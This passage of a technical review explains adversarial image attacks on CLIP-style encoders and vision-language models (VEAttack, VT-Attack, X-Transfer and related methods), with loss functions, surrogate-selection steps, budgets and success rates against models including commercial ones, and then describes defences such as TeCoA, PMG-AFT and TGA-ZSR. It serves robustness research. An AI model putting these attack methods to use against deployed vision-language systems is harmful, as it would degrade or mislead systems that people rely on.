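The choice of loss matters a great deal for captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score falls only to 39.6 with Euclidean distance in place of cosine similarity, and to 34.3 with KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The researchers suggest that Euclidean distance lets the attack concentrate its changes on a few of a token's numbers, to which the connector may be insensitive. On VQAv2 at 4/255, however, KL divergence was more effective than cosine similarity, reducing accuracy to 33.2% rather than 38.4%.

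Mei and colleagues improved on VEAttack with PA-Attack, after noticing that VEAttack concentrates on a few tokens and can leave parts of the scene recognisable. PA-Attack also pulls the image's features towards a prototype, which is the average of the features of a group of unrelated images. It uses the prototype least similar to the original image. It also weights the patches by attention, and recalculates these weights partway through because the attack shifts the model's attention. At 4/255, it lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score to 4.1 and its VQAv2 accuracy to 32.5%.

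Recent models lost less in the same study. With a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, VEAttack reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's score on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding, from 73.3 to 58.2, and InternVL2-8B's from 62.5 to 46.4. LLaVA was tested on different benchmarks, so the smaller drops may overstate how much more robust the recent models are.

### VT-Attack and attacks on the whole model

Before VEAttack, Wang and colleagues introduced another attack of this kind, VT-Attack, in 2024. It combines three losses. The first moves each patch token away from its original value. The second groups similar patch tokens into clusters and moves each token away from the centre of its original cluster, so that patches showing the same object no longer resemble one another. The third lowers the similarity between the class token and a caption of the image, so it needs the caption and CLIP's text encoder.

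Using the caption added little to the attack. Wang and colleagues measured how well LLaVA's captions matched the original images, using CLIP similarity multiplied by 100. The score was 31.94 without an attack, 22.81 with the class-token loss alone, 20.55 with the two patch-token losses, and 20.33 with all three losses.

VT-Attack also benefits from not depending on the question. On Otter, another model with a CLIP encoder, it succeeded on 91.4% of captions and 71.5% of simple questions, such as whether the picture contains a pen. An attack through the whole model succeeded on 81.2% of captions but only 13.7% of the questions.

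The next table compares these attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, mostly using figures from *VEAttack*. APGD and the attack sequence by Schlarmann and colleagues have full access to the model. The hours are for attacking the whole COCO test set, and those for full-access attacks are estimates from a smaller sample.

| Attack | Access | COCO (CIDEr) | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
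| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 | 8.1% | 25.3% | 25.5 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | Whole model | 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 41.9 |
| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | Encoder | 12.2 | 10.0% | 21.4% | 65.0 |
| VEAttack, 100 steps | Encoder | 7.1 | 10.1% | 38.4% | 8.5 |

An attack with full access to the model is still stronger, especially on question answering. An attacker who can see the model's answers can search for an image that produces wrong ones, whereas VEAttack can only remove useful information and leave the model to guess. But one set of VEAttack images did more damage on each task than APGD images computed for the other. APGD images computed to spoil captions left VQAv2 accuracy at 45.9%, and those computed for VQAv2 left the caption score at 58.5.

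*VEAttack* reports an eightfold speedup over the sequence of attacks, but that figure comes from a faster variant with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. At the same 4/255 budget, the speedup is about fivefold. Adding the language model to VEAttack's objective nearly quadrupled the time and barely changed the result. The caption score went from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset.

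VT-Attack is slow because it runs for 1,000 steps, each taking about as long as one of VEAttack's. When Mei and colleagues gave it only 150 steps, it left the caption score at 29.5. It is still the better attack on VQAv2, possibly because it can break the language model so completely that the model cannot guess well either. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA sometimes responded to attacked images with strings of repeated words, and could not give a sensible answer even to "What is artificial intelligence?".

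### Images made against robust encoders transfer better

Adversarial fine-tuning makes encoders harder to attack, but the resulting encoders are also useful to attackers. *VEAttack* tested this with two robust versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14: TeCoA, fine-tuned with class names, and FARE, fine-tuned without labels. It computed adversarial images on one encoder and showed them to models that use another. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

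| Images computed on | LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images made against CLIP barely harm the model with FARE, whose score goes from 102.4 to 100.4. Images made against FARE cut the score of the model with ordinary CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7. (One score rises under attack because the researchers attacked 500 images but measured the unattacked scores on the full dataset.)

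The researchers' explanation is that a robust encoder does not respond to the fine, noise-like changes that fool ordinary CLIP. To move its features, PGD has to change the image content that encoders detect, and other encoders respond to those changes too. Measurements of the patch tokens fit this explanation. Adversarial images computed on FARE moved CLIP's tokens far, while those computed on CLIP hardly moved FARE's. This confirms that the transfer is lopsided, but the researchers did not directly test whether fine-grained noise is the cause. The encoders' shared origin cannot fully explain the lopsided transfer, because CLIP and FARE are just as closely related whichever one the attack is computed on.

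The same pattern appears when the task is to find the right text for an image. Using FARE instead of CLIP as the surrogate raised VEAttack's success rate against ALBEF, a different image-text model, from 16.6% to 35.4%.

A robust encoder is not a good surrogate for every target. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested how well attacks transfer between LLaVA models with different robust encoders. Attacks transferred well among the CLIP-based encoders and between two larger encoders of another family. They transferred poorly between the two families, even though all the LLaVA models used the same language model.

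The table also shows that FARE's model does worse on attack images computed on TeCoA, where it scores 25.1, than on those computed on FARE itself, where it scores 48.6. A defender who tested FARE only with VEAttack on FARE's own weights would therefore overestimate its robustness.

Switching to a robust encoder still helps. The most damaging images in the table reduce LLaVA-1.5's score to 3.7 with CLIP, but only to about 25 with TeCoA or FARE. Publishing a robust encoder does little extra harm to systems that use ordinary CLIP, because attackers can already compute images on CLIP itself. It does more harm to systems with other encoders, such as Qwen-VL, whose score falls to 101.4 with images computed on FARE but only to 131.2 with images computed on CLIP.

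All these transfer attacks used fairly large budgets, 8/255 between versions of CLIP and 16/255 for MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. The TeCoA and FARE encoders were trained against changes of only 4/255, and *VEAttack* does not report whether robust encoders are better surrogates at that budget.

### Transfer to models with other encoders

Encoders that developers have trained further for one model make poor surrogates for attacking other models. At 16/255, VEAttack images computed on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder reduced that model's caption score to 9.1 but left LLaVA-1.5-7B's at 114.5. Images computed on Qwen-VL's encoder did no better against other models.

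Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Grounding-Driven Attack*, 2026) tested VT-Attack and similar methods, but not VEAttack, on newer models. They computed the adversarial images on CLIP's ViT-L/14 with a budget of 8/255, and counted an attack as successful when another AI model judged that the caption no longer fitted the original image. VT-Attack succeeded on 99.8% of images for OpenFlamingo, 46.0% for LLaVA-1.5, 31.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 28.2% for Kimi-VL. Some of these successes are probably ordinary captioning mistakes, since even the weakest attacks scored between 13% and 21% on the newer models.

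The gap between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 is surprising, because both use a CLIP ViT-L/14. It may exist because LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version, which had additional training. If so, even a small difference between two public encoders can protect a model from much of an attack.

That protection weakens when the attacker uses several surrogates. With three CLIP encoders and random changes to the image during the attack, VT-Attack succeeded on 63.7% of images against GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues' new method, which concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the image that a caption mentions, reached 81.7%. None of their surrogates was a robust encoder, so it remains untested whether adding FARE or TeCoA would strengthen such attacks on commercial models.

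## One perturbation that works on many images and many encoders

VEAttack and similar methods need a new computation for every photo. A universal perturbation, by contrast, is one fixed pattern that misleads a model when added to almost any image, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it on thousands of images. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns for image classifiers in 2017. A pattern could threaten every system built on a CLIP-style encoder only if it also worked on encoders that the attacker does not have.

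### AdvCLIP, which needs the victim's own encoder

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attacked CLIP with a universal patch, the same small pattern placed in the bottom right corner of every image. The victim trains only a small layer on top of a public encoder. The attacker has the same encoder but does not know the victim's task.

A generator network produces the patch. It is trained to push the embedding of a patched image away from those of the original image and its caption, and to change which images are neighbours in the embedding space. The training aims to move each image far from its original class because the layer the victim adds may shift the boundaries between classes.

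A single patch works well against models that use the encoder it was made on. A patch computed on CLIP's ViT-B/16 made an ImageNet classifier built on that encoder misclassify 99.7% of images. Adversarially training the layer added to the encoder gave little protection. In one image-to-text retrieval test, the damage fell from 67 to 55 points for a ResNet-50 encoder but rose from 66 to 77 points for ViT-B/16.

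Huang and colleagues later tested AdvCLIP's patches on nine CLIP-style encoders. They measure an attack's success rate as the share of a model's score that it removes, so an attack that cuts accuracy from 80% to 20% has a success rate of 75%. Across eight classification datasets, the ViT-B/16 patch had an average success rate of 3.1%.

AdvCLIP computes its patch on a single encoder, ViT-B/16, and does nothing to make it work on others, but that may explain only part of the result. The nine encoders include ViT-B/16. If the average counts that encoder, near-total success on it alone would bring the ImageNet figure to about 10%, but the measured figure was 2.5%. Zhou and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on CLIP's embeddings rather than zero-shot classification, which could account for some of the difference.

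### How X-Transfer chooses its surrogates

X-Transfer, the attack that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes one perturbation on many surrogate encoders. With k surrogates f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>k</sub>, the untargeted version solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼<sub>x</sub> means an average over many images, all of which receive the same δ. The attack compares each encoder's output only with that same encoder's output for the original image, so the surrogates can have embeddings of different sizes.

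Computing gradients on every surrogate at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer keeps a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and uses only 4, 8 or 16 of them at each step. It treats the selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing among options while still learning how much reward each one gives. The reward for choosing an encoder is the similarity that remains between its embeddings of the altered and original images. A high reward means that the perturbation has not yet fooled that encoder.

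Each step works as follows:

1. Score every encoder in the pool and select the k with the highest scores.
2. Add the current perturbation to 1,024 images and run them through the selected encoders.
3. Update the running average of the similarity for each selected encoder.
4. Take one PGD step of 0.5/255 to lower the average similarity, within a budget of 12/255.

The score of encoder i is

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

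where R<sub>i</sub> is its running average, n<sub>i</sub> is how often X-Transfer has selected it and n is the total number of selections. The second term favours encoders that X-Transfer has rarely tried.

Suppose that n is 1,000. An encoder with a similarity of 0.8 and 100 selections scores 0.8 + 0.37 = 1.17. A second encoder, which the perturbation already fools, has a similarity of 0.3 and 40 selections, so it scores 0.3 + 0.59 = 0.89. If X-Transfer had selected the second encoder only 15 times, its score would be 0.3 + 0.96 = 1.26, and X-Transfer would select it before the first.

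Computing the perturbation takes one pass through ImageNet, about 1,250 steps. Using COCO images instead lowered the average success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%, so the choice of images matters little.

### Results on nine other encoders

The nine test encoders, none of which is in the pools, are five from OpenAI and one each from the SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP families. The table gives the share of the score that each perturbation removes. The last column reports results for finding the right caption for a COCO image.

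| Perturbation | Average of eight datasets | ImageNet | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC (best earlier method) | 51.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Meta-UAP | 50.8% | 30.9% | 42.5% |
| X-Transfer's loss, one surrogate | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% |

C-PGC is a 2024 attack computed on one CLIP encoder. Meta-UAP uses three ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and does almost as well as C-PGC on average, so a single CLIP surrogate brings little benefit.

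X-Transfer's loss does no better than earlier methods when it uses only one surrogate, so its advantage comes from the pool of surrogates. But the loss still has to suit the pool. When Huang and colleagues combined the pool of 16 with the more specialised loss of ETU, another 2024 attack on CLIP, the success rate was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% of ETU alone.

Larger pools help less and less. Doubling the pool from 16 to 32 encoders adds 4.4 points, and doubling it again adds 2.0.

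Some of the test encoders are closely related to encoders in the pools. For example, the two larger pools contain a bigger SigLIP encoder trained on the same data as the SigLIP test encoder. OpenAI's encoders are a cleaner test because no encoder in the pools was trained on OpenAI's private dataset. X-Transfer beat the earlier methods on all five OpenAI encoders and on the other four test encoders.

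These results use a budget of 12/255, three times the 4/255 common in tests of robust encoders. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which develops another universal attack, notes that transfer is still limited at low budgets.

### Uneven damage to vision-language models

Huang and colleagues added the same perturbations to the input images of four vision-language models. This table gives the share of the COCO caption score (CIDEr) that the perturbations removed.

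| Model | Encoder | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 12.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.1% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |

The damage differs greatly between models with the same type of encoder, so the encoder alone does not determine it. Image resolution may be one reason, since the researchers stretched the 224 × 224 pixel perturbation to 364 pixels for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4. The language model may also matter. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang and colleagues compared attention maps and found that LLaVA relied on different parts of an image than its encoder emphasised.

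X-Transfer is much weaker than an attack computed for each photo on the model's own encoder. VEAttack, an attack of that kind, cut LLaVA-1.5's caption score by 94% with a perturbation limit one third the size of X-Transfer's.

Using more surrogates sometimes weakened the attack on question answering. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, the pool of 32 surrogates reduced accuracy more than the pool of 64 on all four models. With the larger pool, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0% of its accuracy.

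X-Transfer also has a targeted version, which moves every image's embedding towards the embedding of a chosen text. Perturbations made with the pool of 64 caused the nine encoders to rank the attacker's text first for 80.4% of images, averaged over ten texts. One text described a great white shark flying over a bridge. When the perturbation for that text was added to a photo of a city, LLaVA reported a shark flying over a city.

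Surprisingly, the targeted perturbations also damaged captions more overall than the untargeted one on three of the four models. LLaVA's caption score fell by an average of 45.9% with the targeted perturbations, compared with 29.6% with the untargeted one. X-Transfer's untargeted results therefore understate how much a universal perturbation can damage these models' captions.

Later work has extended targeted attacks to commercial models. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compute a universal perturbation for any target image, not just for a text. On images not used to compute the perturbation, their success rate was higher than that of the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

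### How much the selection rule matters

Huang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing surrogates. Random selection reached 66.9%, and a rule that mixes random selection with picking the encoders hardest to fool reached 69.0%, compared with 69.2% for the bandit score. They conclude that favouring encoders not yet fooled is the main reason X-Transfer works.

The reported results instead suggest that most of the benefit comes from using many different encoders, however the attacker picks them. Going from one surrogate to random selection from a pool of 16 adds 18.5 points, while the bandit score adds only 2.3 more.

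Rotating through the pool also saves a lot of compute. With 16 encoders, using all of them at every step took 8.0 GPU-days, using four took 2.3, and using one took 0.3 with almost the same success. Attackers may not need that much, because Huang and colleagues published their perturbations as a ready-made collection for testing models.

### Aiming at components inside the encoder

X-Transfer compares only the encoder's final embeddings. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) looks for weak points inside the encoder. Each layer of a vision transformer computes three vectors for every patch: a query, a key and a value. Comparing queries with keys gives the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. The values hold the content that passes between patches.

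The researchers computed a separate universal perturbation against each component, with a budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful when the model's answer changed enough in meaning. These are the success rates on LLaVA-1.5 when asked to name the main object in a photo:

| Component attacked | All layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 31.0% | 65.8% | 88.3% | 29.7% |
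| Queries | 15.2% | 60.7% | 35.8% | 15.4% |
| Keys | 15.8% | 81.4% | 48.0% | 16.3% |
| Values | 21.8% | 65.5% | 93.6% | 36.2% |

Attacking the values in the middle layers works best, and attacking them in all layers at once is far less effective. Kim and colleagues suggest that the encoder combines information from across the image in the middle layers, so damage there reaches the language model most directly.

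On VQAv2, the middle-layer attack cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.0% to 0.3%, while a universal attack on the final embedding left it at 72.1%. An accuracy of 0.3% is worse than guessing, and LLaVA-1.5 often produced repeated or meaningless phrases. The difference was much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL, where accuracy was 42.8% under the middle-layer attack and 45.7% under the final-embedding attack.

As with AdvCLIP, the attacker needs the victim's encoder. But one perturbation computed on EVA-CLIP changed most captions from both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have different language models. Light JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 96.1% to 49.3% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 96.4% to 88.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

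In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) instead compute universal perturbations through a whole vision-language model, including its language model. They report cutting LLaVA's COCO caption score by 73.1%, compared with 29.6% for X-Transfer. The X-Transfer figure is identical to the one Huang and colleagues published, so the two attacks may not have been tested under the same conditions.

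### What the visible patterns suggest

Untargeted perturbations usually look like noise, but many of X-Transfer's look like buildings mixed with shapes that resemble meaningless lettering. As the pool grows, the patterns become clearer and the attack succeeds more often. Vision-language models seem to respond to the lettering. For example, LLaVA described one altered photo of a mountain river as a book cover.

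To find out where the patterns come from, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on four encoders that had been fine-tuned on captioned aerial and satellite images. These perturbations looked like aerial imagery even when computed on ImageNet photos, so the patterns seem to reflect what the encoders learned in training. The researchers suspect that buildings appear because of the web images used to train most encoders, but they did not test this.

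People can't reliably predict how an encoder will classify a pattern by looking at it. When the perturbation was added to images from a dataset of scenes, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 31% of them as a cheese factory. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images, it classified 99% as a ray (the fish).

The patterns may appear because a perturbation computed on many encoders has to use features that most of them have learned. Kim and colleagues observed that after their attack, the value vectors in some layers looked nearly the same whatever the photo showed, as if the perturbation had overridden the photo's content. This may explain why one pattern works on so many photos.

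### Robust encoders against other kinds of change

Huang and colleagues also tested FARE and TeCoA, in versions trained against changes of up to 2/255. They tried the usual perturbation, an L2 perturbation and a patch. The L2 perturbation limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot. The patch completely replaces part of the image. The table gives the share of zero-shot accuracy removed, averaged over the eight datasets.

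| Encoder | Perturbation within 12/255 | L2 perturbation | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary encoders, pool of 64 | 75.6% | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| FARE | 13.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% |
| TeCoA | 6.6% | 27.0% | 95.8% |

Both robust encoders resisted the usual perturbation well, although its budget was six times the one used to train them. However, X-Transfer's pools contain no robust encoders. Adding FARE or TeCoA to a pool might produce a stronger attack, since *VEAttack* found that robust encoders are good surrogates for several other models.

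FARE and TeCoA gave weaker protection against L2 perturbations and almost none against patches. The researchers penalised the size of L2 perturbations and patches but set no fixed limit, so this does not show that patches are more dangerous at equal strength. They also used weaker penalties with larger pools of encoders, which may partly explain why the success rate of patches on ordinary encoders rose from 55.9% with 32 encoders to 96.0% with 64. A large enough patch could also cover the object. Even so, patches removed as much accuracy from FARE and TeCoA as from ordinary encoders, so training against small pixel changes gave no measurable protection against patches.

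## Adversarial fine-tuning guided by class names

TeCoA, one of the two robust encoders in those tests, was trained with the first method for making CLIP's zero-shot classification robust, text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the method in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, posted in December 2022 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2023. They wanted an encoder adversarially trained on one dataset to also resist attacks on datasets it had never seen. Two later methods, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, keep TeCoA's loss and add terms that hold the encoder closer to the original CLIP.

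### Why ordinary class labels damage the match with text

An ordinary image classifier ends in a layer with one learned vector per class. Each training label is one-hot, a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Adversarial training adjusts the encoder and the final layer together until the layer can distinguish attacked images of cats from attacked images of dogs.

That objective does not involve the text encoder. Training could move every cat photo to a part of the embedding space far from any text about cats, and the loss would still fall as long as the final layer changed to match. Zero-shot classification would then fail, because it compares image embeddings with text embeddings. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025), a review of eight papers on defending CLIP, describes this outcome. Standard adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP more robust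 on that dataset, but its accuracy on 15 others collapsed.

One-hot labels also contain no information about how classes are related. The label for "cat" differs from the label for "dog" as much as it differs from the label for "truck". Text embeddings do contain this information. In the simplified example from the first section, "A photo of a cat." has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "A photo of a dog." and 0 with "A photo of a truck."

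Mao and Yang (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* that this structure lets robustness transfer to new tasks. For example, training that keeps the embeddings of attacked cat photos close to the text embedding of "cat" may also protect lynx photos, because the text embedding of "lynx" is probably nearby.

### The loss and one training step

TeCoA replaces the learned final layer with the text embeddings of the class names. Let f be the image encoder being trained, g the frozen text encoder and t<sub>k</sub> a sentence such as "This is a photo of a {class k}". For an image x of class y, with K classes in total, the loss is

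$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(x,y) = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(t_k))/\tau}}$$

TeCoA's loss closely resembles the half of CLIP's original loss that trains the model to pick the right caption for an image, except that the wrong answers are the other class names in the dataset rather than the other captions in the batch. It is also the standard cross-entropy classification loss, so TeCoA differs from ordinary adversarial training mainly in using fixed text embeddings in place of a classifier's learned vectors.

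Before training starts, the text encoder computes one embedding for each class name. These embeddings never change. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and attack each one with PGD, using the current encoder. The attack raises the loss, which pushes the image away from its own class name and towards the others.
2. Run the attacked images through the image encoder and compute their cosine similarity with all K class-name embeddings.
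3. Convert the similarities into probabilities and compute the loss for the correct class.
4. Update the image encoder's weights to lower that loss.

In the earlier cat photo example, the attack cuts the probability of "cat" from 89% to 11%, which raises the loss from 0.11 to 2.23. The weight update lowers the loss by moving the attacked photo's embedding back towards the text embedding of "cat". The text embeddings stay fixed, so the encoder cannot reduce the loss by moving both the image and text embeddings somewhere new.

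However, the loss only requires the correct class to score higher than the other classes on the list, and it does not depend on any text outside the list. Schlarmann and colleagues raised this as one of two objections to TeCoA when they introduced the label-free method FARE.

### The original results

Mao and colleagues report that their approach raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. Mao and Yang's poster gives an average improvement of 24% over 16 datasets, with no explanation for the difference.

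The study also compared two ways of adapting the encoder. Full fine-tuning changes all of its weights. Visual prompt tuning keeps the weights frozen and learns extra input values, such as a pattern added to every image. Full fine-tuning worked better than visual prompt tuning when training used text guidance, but worse when it didn't.

A plausible reason is that fine-tuning can change what the encoder has learned far more freely. This helps when the loss protects the match between images and text but does damage otherwise. A later paper from a separate group supports the advantage of fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PMG-AFT, compared fine-tuning and visual prompts using this loss. Fine-tuning gave an average robust accuracy of 27.0% and a clean accuracy of 47.0%,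 compared with 18.3% and 28.5% for visual prompts.

### What changed when others retrained TeCoA

Mao and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 encoder for ten epochs (passes through the training data), with two PGD steps per image and a budget of 1/255. To get a fair baseline for FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA for two epochs with ten PGD steps per image. Both versions use 20 attack steps per training image in total, but the retraining uses stronger attacks.

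This table compares the two versions, using AutoAttack's two APGD attacks. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets that neither encoder was trained on.

| Encoder (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 1/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2% | 0% | 0% | 64.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
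| TeCoA, original | 54.6% | 35.8% | 3.4% | 50.3% | 38.2% | 9.8% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 8.0% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 9.6% |

On ImageNet, the dataset used for training, the new settings added 15.7 points of clean accuracy and 17.4 points of robust accuracy at 1/255. On the other datasets, they added 2.8 points of clean accuracy and no robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues also chose their own learning rate, so the number of attack steps may not explain the whole change.

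Neither version resists attacks well at 4/255, because both were trained at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore also trained TeCoA at 2/255 and 4/255, with ViT-L/14, the larger encoder that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use. Mao and colleagues had never trained a ViT-L/14, so VEAttack's LLaVA tests use a retrained TeCoA encoder.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) later tested the published TeCoA weights for ViT-L/14 with AutoAttack at 4/255. The encoder's accuracy under attack was 42.0% on ImageNet and averaged 25.0% on 12 other datasets. The larger training budget and the larger encoder probably both contributed to the improvement.

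### PMG-AFT and the drift away from CLIP

TeCoA reduces clean accuracy, which led Wang and colleagues (not the group behind VT-Attack) to measure how far fine-tuning moves an encoder's weights. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and tracked the distance between its weights and the original CLIP's. The distance grew during both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning, but it grew more during adversarial fine-tuning.

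Their explanation is that attacked images look unlike the images CLIP learned from, so classifying them correctly takes a bigger change to the weights. Average clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets also fell more with TeCoA, from 60.0% for the original CLIP to 47.0%, compared with 54.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, distance in weights is only indirect evidence of lost knowledge, because some weights matter much more than others.

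PMG-AFT, short for pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning, does not restrict the weights themselves. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP and uses that copy's predictions as a guide. If x′ is the attacked version of image x, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(x',y) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P_0(x')\big) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P(x)\big)$$

P gives the probabilities that the encoder in training assigns to the class names, P<sub>0</sub> gives those of the original CLIP, and D<sub>KL</sub> is KL divergence. The first term is TeCoA's loss. The second keeps the trained encoder's predictions for an attacked image close to the original CLIP's predictions for the same attacked image. The third keeps them close to its own predictions for the unaltered image. Wang and colleagues got the best results with α and β both set to 1.

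They tested the encoders with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Adding the terms one at a time gave these averages over the 16 datasets:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA's loss alone | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| With the original CLIP's predictions | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| With both extra terms | 55.7% | 32.0% |

The original CLIP's predictions therefore restore most of the lost clean accuracy but add little robustness. A likely reason is that the frozen CLIP also receives the attacked image and has no protection against it. The attack is computed on the encoder being trained, but *VEAttack* showed that images made against robust encoders often mislead ordinary CLIP too. When that happens, the second term trains the encoder towards a wrong answer. Most of the added robustness comes from the third term, which also lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

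The full PMG-AFT method gains 4.99 points of robust accuracy and 8.72 points of clean accuracy over TeCoA. Nearly two thirds of the robust gain comes from three of the 16 datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, which all contain very small images, as TinyImageNet does. On TinyImageNet itself, PMG-AFT is less robust than TeCoA (14.8% compared with 19.3%), which fits its aim of reducing overfitting to the training data.

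The robust accuracies in this test are too high because the attack was weak. Even the original CLIP kept 17.4%, while the stronger attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues left it with 0.3% at the same budget on a similar set of datasets. When Wang and colleagues switched to AutoAttack, CLIP fell to 1.7%, TeCoA to 10.3% and PMG-AFT to 17.9%. TeCoA's robust accuracy fell by more than half, but PMG-AFT's lead over it grew from 5.0 to 7.6 points.

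The researchers also tried matching the encoder's features, rather than its predictions, to the original CLIP's. With Euclidean distance, this gave 22.9% robust accuracy and 38.3% clean accuracy, both worse than TeCoA alone. The original CLIP's features for attacked images may be a poor target, so this result does not rule out feature matching in general. FARE instead matches the original CLIP's features for unaltered images.

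PMG-AFT takes longer to train because every attacked image also has to go through the frozen CLIP. An epoch on TinyImageNet took 849 seconds on two GPUs, compared with 551 for TeCoA and 234 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### TGA-ZSR and text-guided attention

TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness) looks at which parts of an image match the class name. Its developers presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and extended it in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026). They compute a score for each patch p by multiplying its patch token by the text embedding:

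$$A(x)_p = f(x)_p \cdot g(t)$$

Arranging the scores in a grid, enlarging the grid to the size of the image and normalising it gives a map of where the image resembles the text. For a photo of a goldfish and the text "This is a photo of a goldfish", the patches showing the fish should score highest. (Despite the name, these are not the attention weights inside the transformer.)

Yu and colleagues found that attacks shift this map. TGA-ZSR therefore adds two terms to the classification loss, where A is the map from the encoder in training and A<sub>0</sub> the map from the original CLIP:

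$$\|A(x')-A_0(x)\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|A(x)-A_0(x)\|_2$$

The first term pulls the encoder's map for an attacked image toward the original CLIP's map for the unaltered image, and is meant to add robustness. The second pulls the encoder's map for the unaltered image toward the same target, to protect clean accuracy. The original CLIP receives only unaltered images in both terms, so an attack cannot distort its output as it can in PMG-AFT.

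Among these three methods, only TGA-ZSR has loss terms that act directly on the patch tokens, which LLaVA uses. But each score in its map reduces a patch token of hundreds of numbers to one number, its match with one text. An attack could still change the token greatly in other directions without affecting the score, so a stable map does not mean that a language model receives stable features.

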